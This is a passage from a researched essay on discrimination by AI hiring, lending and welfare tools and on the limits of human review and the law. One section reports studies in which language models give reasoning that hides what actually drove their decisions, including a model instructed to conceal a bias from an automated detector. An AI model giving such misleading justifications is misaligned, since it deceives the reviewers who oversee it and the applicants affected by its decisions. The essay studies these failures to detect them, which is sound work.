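Hofmann and colleagues attribute this to what people notice. Developers know about open racism and filter it out, but common human-rating datasets contain no examples that would teach a model to treat speakers of both dialects equally. The explanation is plausible, but the comparison can't prove it because GPT-3.5 differed from GPT-3 in more than its preference training. All these models are also old now.

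### Whether newer models still do it

Models from 2024 and 2025 still showed the prejudice. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) tested 19 models, including GPT-5, from nine organisations. In one experiment, the models judged short biographies in which only the person's name changed. In another, they judged short self-introductions in either standard or African American English. One of the questions was whether the person was hireable.

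| Change in the text | Change in "hireable" judgements | Models that moved in this direction |
|---|---|---|
| Black name instead of a white one | +3.1 points | 19 of 19 |
| Arab name instead of a white one | +7.6 points | 19 of 19 |
| African American English instead of standard English | −30.5 points | 19 of 19 |

An auditor who swapped names and asked about hiring would conclude that these models slightly favour Black applicants. The dialect test shows a bias in the opposite direction, about ten times as large. Törnberg suggests that developers corrected the name bias because anyone can see a lower score for Lakisha than for Emily, but left the less visible dialect bias alone. This explanation fits what raters can and can't see, but companies rarely publish enough about their training to confirm it.

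The size of the dialect effect is somewhat uncertain because it comes from only 15 pairs of self-introductions. The effect is also probably smaller in real job applications. Törnberg created the pairs by applying features of the dialect systematically, which few applicants would do, and Hofmann and colleagues found that a higher density of such features produces stronger stereotypes.

The prejudice can get worse when a model compares people directly. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three models rate the paired tweets from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as intelligence and rudeness. The models already favoured standard English when they rated each tweet separately. When they saw both versions together, the gaps mostly grew, by an average of 52 per cent for DeepSeek-V3. Using a model to rank job candidates is closer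 to the side-by-side test, so a reviewer who tests one text at a time may underestimate the problem.

In side-by-side comparisons, telling the models which dialect each tweet was in often widened the gaps. Kondapally and colleagues say this contradicts the earlier finding that models are more positive when race is mentioned explicitly. But Hofmann and colleagues asked about African Americans in general, while here the models rated a particular text with a dialect label attached. A model could describe a group positively and still give lower ratings to the way its members write.

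Kondapally and colleagues also tried to correct one model, Llama-3.1-8B, by training it to give each dialect tweet the score it had given the standard version. When the model rated tweets separately, this narrowed the gap for about half the traits but widened it for others. The correction did not carry over reliably to side-by-side comparisons, where results were inconsistent. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) reports discrimination in German as well.

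The most recent models may be less biased about names. In *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026) had GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol score 572 CVs for jobs in 11 occupations. Changing the name, or stating the candidate's gender, ethnicity or region of origin, had no significant effect on scores or rankings. But when the researchers repeated a run with identical CVs, an average of 18 per cent of the top five candidates lost their place with Sol, and 30 per cent with Luna. Variation on this scale could hide a small bias. The study also did not test dialect, so it doesn't show whether the prejudice that Törnberg found has gone.

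### Whether written reasoning opens the box

A model's written reasoning can omit what influenced its answer, so it is risky for a reviewer to rely on it instead of attributions or internal features. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) gave early evidence of this. The researchers arranged the example questions in a prompt so that the correct answer was always (A). Models then chose (A) more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and their reasoning justified the choice without mentioning the pattern.

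That cue was artificial, but *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) looked for influences that could matter in real decisions. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 acted as a loan officer and received two versions of each application, identical except for a sentence about the applicant's religion. Applicants from a minority religion got the loan 3.7 percentage points more often. In one pair, the model wrote that the applicant's debts were too high for their income when it refused the loan, but that the same debts were acceptable when it approved it. The model cited religion in its reasoning in only 12.4 per cent of the cases where the decision flipped.

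Another pair concerned a janitor with an income of $156,564. When the application described him as Caucasian, the model wrote that this income was implausible for a janitor and raised the possibility of fraud. When it described him as African American, the model wrote that the income was strong and approved the loan. Either explanation would look reasonable to someone who saw only that application, so a rater in preference training might well have rewarded both.

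Arcuschin and colleagues call such an influence an unverbalised bias. For a characteristic c, such as religion, they compare two versions of every application, x⁺ with more of c and x⁻ with less of it. The characteristic is an unverbalised bias if it meets two conditions:

- the number of applications that the model approves only as x⁺ differs significantly from the number it approves only as x⁻;
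- the reasoning cites c as a justification in at most 30 per cent of the cases where the decision flipped.

Merely repeating the applicant's religion doesn't count as citing it, but dismissing it as irrelevant does.

The first condition uses McNemar's test, which ignores every application that got the same decision both times. For the religion example, the published difference and significance level imply roughly these numbers:

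| Decision on the two versions | Applications |
|---|---|
| Same decision both times | 2,148 |
| Approved only with the minority religion | 222 |
| Approved only with the majority religion | 130 |

The difference of 92 is 3.7 per cent of the 2,500 applications. If religion had no effect, each of the 352 flips would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss, and about 176 would favour each side. The test statistic is

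(222 − 130)² / (222 + 130) = 24.0,

and chance alone would produce a value this high less than once in a million times. In a sample of 200 applications, the same rates would give about 18 flips one way and 10 the other. The statistic would then be 2.3, well short of the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5 per cent level.

Some of the 352 decisions probably flipped at random, but random flips tend to cancel out, so the test can still detect a bias.

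### Searching for biases automatically

Arcuschin and colleagues let a program choose which characteristics to test, including religion. The program sorts the applications into ten groups by similarity and gives three from each group to a language model, which suggests characteristics that might affect a decision. Another model writes the paired versions, and a third checks that the two versions differ only in the intended way. The program then drops characteristics that the tested model already cites regularly and tests the rest on increasingly large samples.

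Testing many ideas produces false alarms, so the program divides the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by the number of ideas it tests. It tested 84 ideas on Claude's loan decisions, so the threshold for each was about 0.0006.

The researchers applied the method to seven models: Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, QwQ-32B, Grok 4.1 Fast and two sizes of Gemma 3. The table shows how many of them had each kind of unverbalised bias.

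| Task | Applications | Gender | Race or ethnicity | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 1,336 | 5 models | 5 models | Spanish fluency (1) |
| Loans | 2,500 | 5 models | 2 models | English proficiency (3), formal tone (2), religion (1) |
| University admissions | 1,500 | 3 models | 4 models | None |

The effects ranged from 1.5 to 6 percentage points. Every gender bias favoured women, and every racial or ethnic bias favoured minorities. Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that preference training may have overcorrected, though they have no direct evidence for this. Overcorrection would match Törnberg's results for names. A reviewer who looked only for discrimination against women would have missed all the gender biases.

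The researchers report that a third of their confidence intervals include zero, which makes the findings look less certain than they are. They calculated the intervals with a method for two unrelated samples, but both samples contain the same applications. Accounting for this pairing gives an interval of about 2.2 to 5.1 points for the religion effect.

Written reasoning revealed most influences. In QwQ-32B's loan decisions, 99 characteristics had a significant effect, and the program removed 96 because the reasoning cited them often enough. But the remaining three all concerned gender or ethnicity, the influences a reviewer would most want to find. Raters would probably mark down reasoning that cites ethnicity as a reason for a loan decision, so preference training might remove the mention without removing the influence. Arcuschin and colleagues did not test this.

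Training a model to reason at length didn't solve the problem. The reasoning model QwQ-32B and the conventional model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct are built on the same base. The program removed 97.0 per cent of significant influences for QwQ-32B and 97.2 per cent for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, and each model had three unverbalised biases. Arcuschin and colleagues contrast this with work by Chua and Evans, in which reasoning models acknowledged planted hints 59 per cent of the time and other models 7 per cent of the time. A planted hint is probably easier to put into words than a preference learned from millions of texts.

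Grok's reasoning was the most open. For one race-related characteristic in university admissions, it cited race in 67.5 per cent of ordinary applications, compared with 6 per cent for GPT-4.1. It inferred from the name Shanice that an applicant probably belonged to a minority and counted this in her favour. Grok therefore had no unverbalised biases in admissions, but it did not necessarily treat everyone equally. A person reading its reasoning could have found the problem without statistics.

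Some tools write no reasoning for people to read. Ul Haq and colleagues also tested one of these, JEV, a "decision model" that only returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers. Names and stated characteristics changed its scores by at most 0.37 points out of 100. The researchers could detect effects this small because JEV gives nearly the same score each time it receives the same input.

### What is left for people

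These results challenge the proposal to have people inspect a model for discrimination. A program suggested the biases, built the tests and found effects that a careful reader of the model's reasoning would have missed. The researchers also tested the program by instructing a model to favour certain applicants and hide this in its reasoning. The program found 34 of the 40 hidden biases. When they told the model to state the bias openly, the program recognised in all 40 cases that the reasoning cited it.

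But the program can't determine which influences are wrong. Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" for any systematic effect on decisions and leave users to judge whether it is unfair. In hiring, good English raised one model's acceptance rate by 21.5 points and was cited in 79 per cent of its reasoning. That effect may be justified for a job that involves a lot of writing. A lender would find it harder to explain why a borrower's grammar should matter when the finances are the same.

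The program's findings can also be ambiguous. QwQ-32B favoured job applicants who spoke Spanish, although the job didn't require it. To test whether other languages had the same effect, the researchers tried Spanish, French, German and Mandarin on four other models, with 200 pairs each. Spanish raised acceptance by 3.5 to 5 points, while the effects of French and German were close to zero. This suggests that the models respond partly to the ethnic background that Spanish implies. However, the samples were small, and none of the effects was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. A person had to recognise the two possible explanations and design a test to distinguish between them.

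Like any paired test, the search can find only the biases its hypotheses cover, and the quality check removed 42 per cent of the suggested characteristics before testing. It removed age from the hiring test because the program had made candidates look older by giving them more work experience, which could have explained any difference in results. Age is a protected attribute in many countries, and a person could have designed a cleaner comparison. The results also vary by chance. When the researchers repeated the loan test five times on one model, they found a gender bias every time but a bias over minority ethnicity only twice.

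The program accepts suggestions from people, and people who know the applicants may make better suggestions. In the loan test for English proficiency, the version in poor English contained frequent grammatical errors, and three models approved it less often. A program, or a person unfamiliar with African American English, can misclassify some of its features as errors, such as leaving out "is" or using "ain't". Someone who speaks the dialect could recognise this possible proxy for race and suggest a test that separates dialect from mistakes.

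## Whether human reviewers notice discrimination and act on it

A reviewer who recognises a proxy, such as a dialect that a model treats as bad English, still has to act on it. Most experiments on whether people do so concern single decisions, in which a recruiter or loan officer sees a finished model's advice and chooses whether to follow it. The few that involve training, such as the loan studies led by Nakao and Taka, mostly used members of the public. The experiments on single decisions are therefore only indirect evidence about reviewers during training, but they do test human review, which many employers rely on as a safeguard. In a 2024 survey by the company Resume Builder, cited in *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), only 21 per cent of companies rejected applicants without human review.

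Reviewers can let a biased model's discrimination through because of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice without enough checking. They can also show algorithm aversion, the tendency to ignore a machine's advice even when it is better than their own judgement, and so replace a fairer model's advice with their own discrimination.

### Professionals who knew the AI could discriminate

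The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, ran an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, 2024).

The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public to play the applicants. The participants' stand-in for a job was adding up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. Their stand-in for repaying a loan was to receive 100 units of an experimental currency, invest them to get 300, and send back whatever amount they chose.

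The researchers used the results to train models that predict who would do well. The "generic" version used sex and nationality as well as age, education, income and an interview score. The "fair" version left out sex and nationality, an approach called fairness through unawareness. Income could still have acted as a proxy for sex. They had tried software that corrects bias more actively, but could not get satisfactory results for sex and nationality at once.

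Each professional then chose between two applicants 12 times, with the generic AI, the fair AI or no AI. Their pay depended on how many sums one of their chosen applicants had solved, or how much that applicant had repaid, so they gained from choosing well, as a real employer or lender would.

The researchers told users of the generic AI that it took sex and nationality into account and that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. They also showed users how much weight the AI gave each characteristic and which type of applicant it preferred. For every pair of applicants, the screen displayed a grade for each characteristic, so a man might have two plus signs for his sex and the woman next to him two minus signs. In the experiment by Goyal and colleagues, people had to work out that a college stood for gender, but in this experiment the screen showed the discrimination directly, so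 opacity was not the obstacle.

| | No AI | "Fair" AI | Generic AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals | 460 | 474 | 477 |
| Sex that they favoured | Women | Neither | Men |
| Nationality that they favoured | German | German | German |

The professionals were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one, so the warning and the minus signs did not reduce the influence of the discriminatory advice. Both generic models strongly favoured men, and the professionals who used them favoured men too.

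On their own, though, the professionals discriminated against men, which doesn't fit the usual story of a biased machine and a fair-minded reviewer. The fair AI reduced this bias but not the preference for German applicants. When the researchers asked the professionals about their preferences beforehand, Germans tended to prefer Germans and Italians to prefer Italians, but 60 per cent of the whole group preferred Germans.

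Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that participants showed algorithm aversion, not automation bias. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points higher than the other, participants chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by following either AI every time. On average, participants earned no more with an AI than without one.

But even weak influence can cause substantial discrimination if it always favours the same group. Suppose an employer fills 1,000 posts, each time choosing between one man and one woman, and its tool always grades the man two points higher. If recruiters follow the tool 55 per cent of the time, they hire 550 men and 450 women. Although the recruiters often overrule the tool, the women's selection rate is only 0.82 times the men's, barely above the minimum in the American four-fifths rule.

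It is unclear why participants trusted both models equally. The generic AI was more accurate, at about 91 per cent for hiring compared with about 85 per cent for the fair one, although both figures may be too high because the researchers did not keep separate test data. Participants who wanted to earn more had a reason to prefer the generic AI, while those who wanted to be fair had a reason to prefer the fair one. These motives could have cancelled out, or many participants may have paid little attention to which model they had.

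### Following a biased shortlist

Wilson, Sim and colleagues found much stronger deference to AI. They asked 528 people to choose candidates for interview in 1,526 scenarios covering 16 occupations. In each scenario, participants had four minutes to read a job description and five CVs and pick three candidates, which left less than 48 seconds per CV.

All the candidates were men, and their names and their memberships in student or cultural associations signalled their race. Each scenario compared white candidates with candidates from one other group. ChatGPT-4o wrote the work histories, and the researchers kept the four for each occupation that human raters had judged most similar in quality.

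The AI's advice was simulated. To make some of it realistic, the researchers had three language models of the kind used for searching text match CVs to job descriptions, and recorded how often they preferred the white candidates:

| Groups compared | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| White and Black | 83.5% | 83.0% |
| White and Asian | 76.5% | 69.5% |
| White and Hispanic | 61.0% | 77.0% |

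These preferences are the opposite of those that Törnberg and others found when they tested chat models with names. The experiment doesn't depend on which direction is more typical, because the researchers reversed these rates for some participants. In the most extreme versions, the AI recommended only white candidates for high-status jobs and only non-white candidates for low-status ones, or the other way round.

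Participants chose white and non-white candidates at the same rate when they had no advice from the AI or when its advice favoured neither group. When the advice favoured one group, participants favoured that group too, up to 90 per cent of the time. It made little difference whether the advice matched or contradicted American stereotypes.

This is clear evidence that biased advice can lead people to discriminate when they would not do so on their own, but weaker evidence that they would follow the advice against their own judgement. The CVs were of similar quality, so participants had little reason to prefer anyone and could use the recommendation as a tie-breaker. We cannot tell from this experiment whether they would have passed over a clearly better candidate. The professionals in the European study could compare candidates on education, income and interview scores, which may partly explain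 why they followed the advice less.

However, recruiters often choose between candidates who are almost equally qualified, and a biased tool can do a lot of harm in those decisions without anyone choosing an obviously worse candidate.

Wilson and colleagues also had some participants take an implicit association test before choosing candidates. In these tests, people sort words or pictures into categories as fast as they can, and the difference in their reaction times indicates which ideas they associate. This one measured associations between race and social status. Taking it first made participants up to 13 per cent more likely to select candidates who did not fit the stereotype for the job.

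The test probably works as a warning, since it draws attention to race and status just before people choose. That would fit Adebayo and colleagues' finding that a warning helped some people notice a flawed image model. But choosing against the stereotype more often is an improvement only if the tool favours the stereotype. If the tool is biased against the stereotype, the same shift would widen the gap. The participants also took the test in the same session as they made their choices, so an employer can't assume a yearly training course would have the same effect.

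### Why reviewers go along

Automation bias best explains the results of the hiring experiment. Participants' own prejudices seem to have mattered little, since neither their implicit associations nor their stated beliefs about race and status changed how the advice affected them. Previous experience with hiring or AI made no difference either. Their views of the recommendations' quality and importance did matter, but under some conditions the advice influenced even people who considered it poor or unimportant.

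In the European study, the reviewers' own preferences affected their choices separately from the AI. Professionals who said they preferred men chose men more often than those who did not, and professionals who preferred Germans chose Germans more often. These preferences affected choices by about the same amount with the fair AI, the generic AI and no AI, so the AI's influence came on top of the reviewers' prejudice and did not replace it. Gaudeul and colleagues had worried that an AI could strengthen the effect of prejudice, because someone who wants to favour Germans could use a fair AI to learn how good each applicant really is, and then give Germans just enough of an advantage.

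People may also apply the same advice differently to different groups. In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Ben Green and Yiling Chen had crowd workers predict defendants' risk with the help of an algorithm. Using it led them to predict higher risk for Black defendants and lower risk for white defendants. Participants also did worse than the algorithm alone, and could not judge its accuracy or their own well.

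Loyalty to the employer can affect even a reviewer who sees the discrimination and disapproves of it. After their experiment, Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed 13 of the professionals and held small workshops with them. Participants distinguished their own biases from those of their organisation and of society. They saw their role as representing their employer's point of view, showed no willingness to challenge its guidelines, and put the company's interests first when these conflicted with their own idea of fairness. A sample of 13 volunteers can't show how common this attitude is, but it is plausible among people whose employer bought the tool and pays their salary.

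An employer needs to know which of these causes applies before choosing a remedy. Hiding the AI's advice from reviewers prevents automation bias but does not address their own prejudices. A course on prejudice does little for a loan officer who already thinks a refusal is unfair but believes the bank wants it.

### Withholding or delaying advice

A model can often estimate how uncertain a prediction is, and people have most reason to think for themselves when the uncertainty is high. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025), an analysis of the technology and British discrimination law, compares two ways to encourage this. The system can withhold uncertain predictions so that the reviewer decides alone, or show them with a prominent warning that slows the reviewer down.

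Withholding uncertain predictions may affect groups unequally even when the same rule applies to everyone. Suppose a lender's model learned from few women and is therefore unsure about 20 per cent of women's applications but only 10 per cent of men's. Women would be twice as likely to be assessed without the model. Whether this helps or harms them depends on the loan officers. The professionals in the European study favoured women when they decided alone, but they also favoured Germans, so an Italian applicant would have gained little. *Unequal Uncertainty* considers both methods legally risky but finds warnings more promising, because they keep the prediction visible and encourage caution.

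A warning alone seems unlikely to make reviewers notice discrimination and act on it. In the European study, users of the generic AI received a plain warning but followed the AI's advice as often as users of the fair AI did.

Employers could also ask reviewers to write down a decision before they see the AI's advice. This would prevent the advice from shaping their first impression, and leave a record of how often they changed their minds and in whose favour. However, it would take up much of the time the tool was supposed to save, and reviewers who expect to see a score later may put little effort into their first judgement. In a weaker version of this approach, the professionals in the European study stated which characteristics mattered to them before seeing any applicants, and the AI still influenced their choices.

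### Reviewing many decisions together

A reviewer who reads one file or shortlist at a time has little chance of noticing a pattern. Suppose two white and two Black candidates are equally good, and a tool recommends two of the four. A tool that ignores race would recommend both white candidates one time in six, so a recruiter who sees this once has no reason to be suspicious. The probability that such a tool would do this four times in a row is 1 in 1,296. Four recruiters who each see one of these lists would not ask questions, although someone who looks at all four together should.

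The same method can reveal bias in the reviewers. Suppose loan officers overturn 30 out of 100 refusals for men and 15 out of 100 for women. Each decision may look reasonable on its own, but the difference is about 2.6 standard errors, so it is probably not due to chance. It might still not be bias if the model made more obvious mistakes about men, and a person would have to reread the files to find out. Gaudeul and colleagues list reviewing overrides among the opportunities identified in their workshops.

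This comparison requires records of the applicants' sex or race for each job, as does any black-box test that compares groups. Neither experiment tested whether reviewers who see such comparisons make fairer decisions. The nearest evidence is the LivedX case, in which someone showed annotators the gap between groups and they then found a real cause of it in students' essays.

EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's summary of its experiment, recommends monitoring outcomes continuously and giving decision-makers data on their performance and possible biases. The professionals had complained about the lack of such feedback, without which they could not judge whether their decisions or the AI's had turned out well.

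They also asked for clearer guidance on when to overrule the AI. Many believed they were better than the AI at judging an applicant's particular situation and personal qualities, and doubted that an AI could grade an interview. The guidance could be to overrule the tool because of information it lacks, such as an explanation for a gap in employment, and to state the reason. That would make it harder to overrule a fair recommendation out of simple preference. But reviewers could still describe a preference as a judgement of character, and prejudice can easily affect how they judge "soft" qualities.

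### What the law asks of a reviewer

European law already treats human review as protection against discrimination. Gaudeul and colleagues list three examples. The General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing. The directive on platform work uses human oversight to address discrimination, and Article 14 of the AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems to reduce risks to fundamental rights.

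Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the provider must design the system so that the people who oversee it can understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

The Act as adopted in 2024 applied these duties to hiring and credit systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them for such systems until December 2027 at the latest, so the original date may no longer apply.

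The professionals in the European experiment had much of what Article 14 requires. They knew that the generic AI used sex and nationality, could see how it graded each applicant, and were free to choose differently. Yet being aware of the risk did not protect them from it. An employer could meet all of Article 14's conditions for oversight and still have discriminatory results.

Colorado has gone further in defining real review. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) summarizes Senate Bill 26-189, which replaces a 2024 AI act. The governor signed the bill on 14 May 2026, and its duties begin on 1 January 2027. It covers tools that materially influence decisions about education, jobs, housing, loans, insurance, health care or essential public services. An employer that rejects an applicant with the help of such a tool must explain the tool's role within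 30 days, and the applicant can then request meaningful human review.

Employers could try to escape these duties by arguing that a person made the real decision. The state's Attorney General adopted rules in November 2026 that make this harder. If a tool ranks or scores an applicant and the employer looks at the result before or during the decision, the rules presume that the result had a material influence on the decision. Staney (2026), who writes a newsletter for recruiters, quotes the rules in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*.

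The employer can rebut this presumption with evidence about the person who decided:

- the person independently reviewed substantial information other than the tool's output;
- the person had the time reasonably necessary to do so;
- the person had the authority and the expertise to conduct the review;
- the employer made a decision that was inconsistent with the output.

The rules give the example of a hiring manager who reviews work samples, interviews every candidate and also sees an AI score. That manager can probably rebut the presumption by documenting the review, but a manager who hires the first name on a ranked list without looking at anything else cannot.

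These conditions address automation bias well. A recruiter with less than 48 seconds for each CV, as in the hiring experiment, would struggle to show that the time was sufficient. But the conditions test whether reviewers are independent, not whether they are fair. Users of the generic AI often departed from its advice, so their employer could have shown many decisions that differed from it, yet as a group they still favoured men. Staney makes the related point that the presumption determines whether the law covers a tool, not whether anyone discriminated.

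An employer that rebuts the presumption can treat the tool as outside the law for that decision, so the rejected applicant may lose the right to an explanation and a review. A biased score's slight influence on the reviewer could then go unexamined because the reviewer had also assessed the applicant honestly.

When the law covers a tool and a rejected applicant asks for human review, the employer must confirm the request within 10 days and finish the review within 45 days. Staney reports that AI may not assist in this review, which rules out further automation bias but not the reviewer's own prejudice. The reviewer also sees only that applicant's file, which seldom shows whether the rejection is part of a pattern.

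The text of the law, published by the Colorado General Assembly, excludes tools that a person uses solely to summarise, organise, translate or present information for human review. A language model that leaves an achievement out of its summary of a CV could affect the decision without scoring the candidate. Whether the exclusion would cover such a model may depend on how literally a court reads "solely".

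*A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that California's regulations, which also take effect on 1 January 2027, cover only technology that substantially replaces human decision-making. A tool falls outside them if a person knows how to interpret its output, analyses the output along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. The professionals in the European experiment would probably have met these conditions, so the regulations would not have covered the discriminatory AI they used. Colorado's definition also includes tools that only guide or assist a decision.

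### Whether Colorado's rules are in force

PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that the state has adopted rules that extend to loan servicing and debt collection. However, Staney wrote on 3 December 2026 that the rules were not yet final. The law's own duties begin on 1 January 2027 either way.

Colorado can't yet enforce its AI law, because Elon Musk's AI company xAI is challenging it in federal court. In April, a magistrate judge issued an order that protects companies from penalties and investigation for any alleged violation up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request to block the law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026).

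The order predates the new law, but according to the law firm Proskauer, xAI has 28 days to file its request after the final adoption of rules under the old law or any replacement. If the adoption on 19 November counts as final, the request is due by 17 December; otherwise, the 28 days have not started.

Enforcement would be limited even afterwards. Only the Attorney General can bring cases under the law, and until 2030 must usually give a company 60 days to correct a violation before doing so. Rejected applicants gain no new right to sue, though they can still use existing discrimination law. While the rules were still a draft, the Attorney General's department said it would focus on "egregious and intentional violations". In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that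 this commitment was not binding, and asked for at least twelve months to comply. The Chamber also complained that the state had published no estimate of compliance costs. This is a fair complaint about human review, since an hour of a qualified person's time for every shortlist could cost more than the tool saves.

### From single decisions to training

Both laws deal mainly with review while a system is in use. Article 14 requires that people can oversee systems "during the period in which they are in use". Colorado requires developers to describe the categories of training data, the tool's known limitations and how people should review its output. Neither provision requires anyone to inspect and correct what a model is learning.

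Automation bias could still affect Heidrich and colleagues' training loop, because agreeing with the model's prediction takes the least effort. The loop first picks the cases the model is least certain about, and these may be close calls for a person too, like the evenly matched candidates in the hiring experiment. If a reviewer accepted half of the roughly 35 wrong labels in the loop's simulated test, about 17 of the model's mistakes would enter the training data marked as correct.

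Reviewers' prejudices could also do damage during training. Gaudeul and colleagues suggest using reviewers' feedback to improve the AI continuously. This would make the review of single decisions part of training, but it would also feed biased overrides back into the model. Users of the fair AI still favoured Germans. If a developer retrained the model on their choices, the model could learn this preference through proxies for nationality.

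Loyalty to the employer may be a smaller problem before a model is released. A reviewer who objects during training asks a colleague to change the model, while a loan officer who objects to a loan refusal may have to go against the bank's policy in front of a customer. But the reviewer still works for the developer, who will notice if a correction delays the release or lowers accuracy.

Reviewers can work more carefully during training because no applicant is waiting for an answer. They can spend hours on a pattern, compare many cases and measure what a correction does before it affects anyone. But this helps little unless they compare results between groups. The crowd workers who made an abuse detector less fair to women by switching off features also had no applicant waiting, but they judged each feature separately and did not see how their choices changed the results.

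## Amsterdam's welfare model: a readable model built under human review

Smart Check was a model that picked out welfare applications for investigation in Amsterdam. The city chose a type of model that people can read, consulted experts and welfare recipients, and compared results between groups before the model affected anyone. Officials found a bias against migrants and seemed to correct it. On live applications, however, the model was biased in the opposite direction, and the city abandoned it. The failure, which opacity did not cause, counts against the fourth premise, that developers can turn people's judgement into a change that removes discrimination without causing more.

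### A model that officials could read

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker decides whether to pass the application on to investigators, who can demand bank statements and visit the applicant's home. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the city finds no wrongdoing in more than half of these investigations. In 2019, officials began designing Smart Check, a model to take over this screening. They hoped it would flag fewer people and be right more often.

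The model used 15 features, including earlier benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file. It did not receive anyone's sex, nationality or age, and the designers tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. They trained it on 3,400 past investigations. Officials explained in *Researchworthiness*, their entry in the government's Algorithm Register, that a flag from the model was only advice. One employee would check whether the application deserved investigation, a second would investigate it, and a third would decide.

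Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine. Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019), in *InterpretML*, released the first software for this type of model, which they say can be as accurate as many black boxes. In its basic form, with 15 features, it calculates

log [p / (1 − p)] = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₁₅(x₁₅),

where p is the risk score, β₀ is a constant and each f is a curve that converts one feature into points. Training goes through the features in turn, many times over. At each step it adds a small decision tree that uses one feature and removes a little of the remaining error, and the trees for a feature add up to its curve. Some versions also include terms for pairs of features.

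Suppose the constant is −0.2 and an applicant gets +0.5 for earlier benefits, +0.3 for assets, −0.1 for addresses and 0 for everything else. The total is 0.5, which corresponds to a score of 0.62. The city flagged anyone above 0.56, so this applicant would be investigated. Without the points for assets, the score would be 0.55 and the model would not flag the application. The model calculates the score by adding these points, so explaining the result doesn't require SHAP or LIME.

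But as with Rudin's rule about prior offences, reading the curve for addresses doesn't reveal whether it puts one group at a disadvantage. Other curves could also fit the data. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (Chang, Tan and colleagues, 2020) found that different ways of training additive models like this one can produce equally accurate results with different or even contradictory curves. Models that rely on only a few features are the easiest to read, but they can also be unfair to small groups.

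### The welfare recipients' objection

The city's data protection officer, Amsterdam's Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved the project. The Participation Council, a 15-member committee that includes advocates and benefit recipients whom the model might flag, did not approve it. Officials presented their plan to the council in autumn 2021, and the council persuaded them to use fewer features and leave out age before releasing the model.

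The council's main advice was still that the city should abandon the experiment. It wrote in March 2022 that using an algorithm was disproportionate because only around 3 per cent of applications are fraudulent. No change to the features or weights could have met that objection. Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024) credits the council with "valuable input" on the design, which is fair as far as the features go.

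### The first test and the repair

In 2022 the city ran the model on applications from the previous year. Staff re-examined those it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The city judged fairness by the false positive share, the share of everyone in a group whom the model wrongly flags. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that later analysed the model, puts this share at 17.68 per cent for non-Dutch applicants and 13.70 per cent for Dutch ones. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14 per cent more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

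The city also tested its caseworkers, which organisations rarely do before introducing a model. The caseworkers had the opposite tendency and wrongly sent more women and more Dutch nationals to investigators.

To correct the model, the city used reweighing, the automatic method that Heidrich and colleagues compared with FairCaipi. This gave less weight to past cases against non-Western applicants. After retraining, the false positive share was almost the same for Western and non-Western applicants. In internal tests, the model appeared to be 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers. Officials wrote in the register that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

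The city had not tested whether the model treated parents differently. Lighthouse's reporters could not see individual records, so they sent their own tests to the city, which ran them and returned the totals. Among people whose applications needed no investigation, the model was more likely to flag full-time parents than others even before reweighing, which widened the difference. The city could not fully reproduce its earlier results when it ran these tests, so the exact figures are uncertain. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned officials of a similar problem, that reweighing might help migrants overall but still leave the model unfair to migrant women.

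### Why the fairness measures conflict

A different measure could have changed which group seemed worse off. The first two columns of the table show Lighthouse's figures for the original model and the miss rates they imply. The last column shows what would happen if the city cancelled a random 35 per cent of the flags on non-Dutch applicants.

| | Non-Dutch | Dutch | Non-Dutch, 35% of flags cancelled |
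|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 53.0% | 34.6% | 34.5% |
| False positive share: wrongly flagged, among everyone | 17.7% | 13.7% | 11.5% |
| False positive rate: flagged, among those not worth investigating | 43.9% | 25.9% | 28.5% |
| False discovery rate: not worth investigating, among those flagged | 33.3% | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Miss rate: not flagged, among those worth investigating | 40.8% | 55.6% | 61.5% |

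The false positive rate was worse for non-Dutch applicants, but the false discovery rate was worse for Dutch ones.

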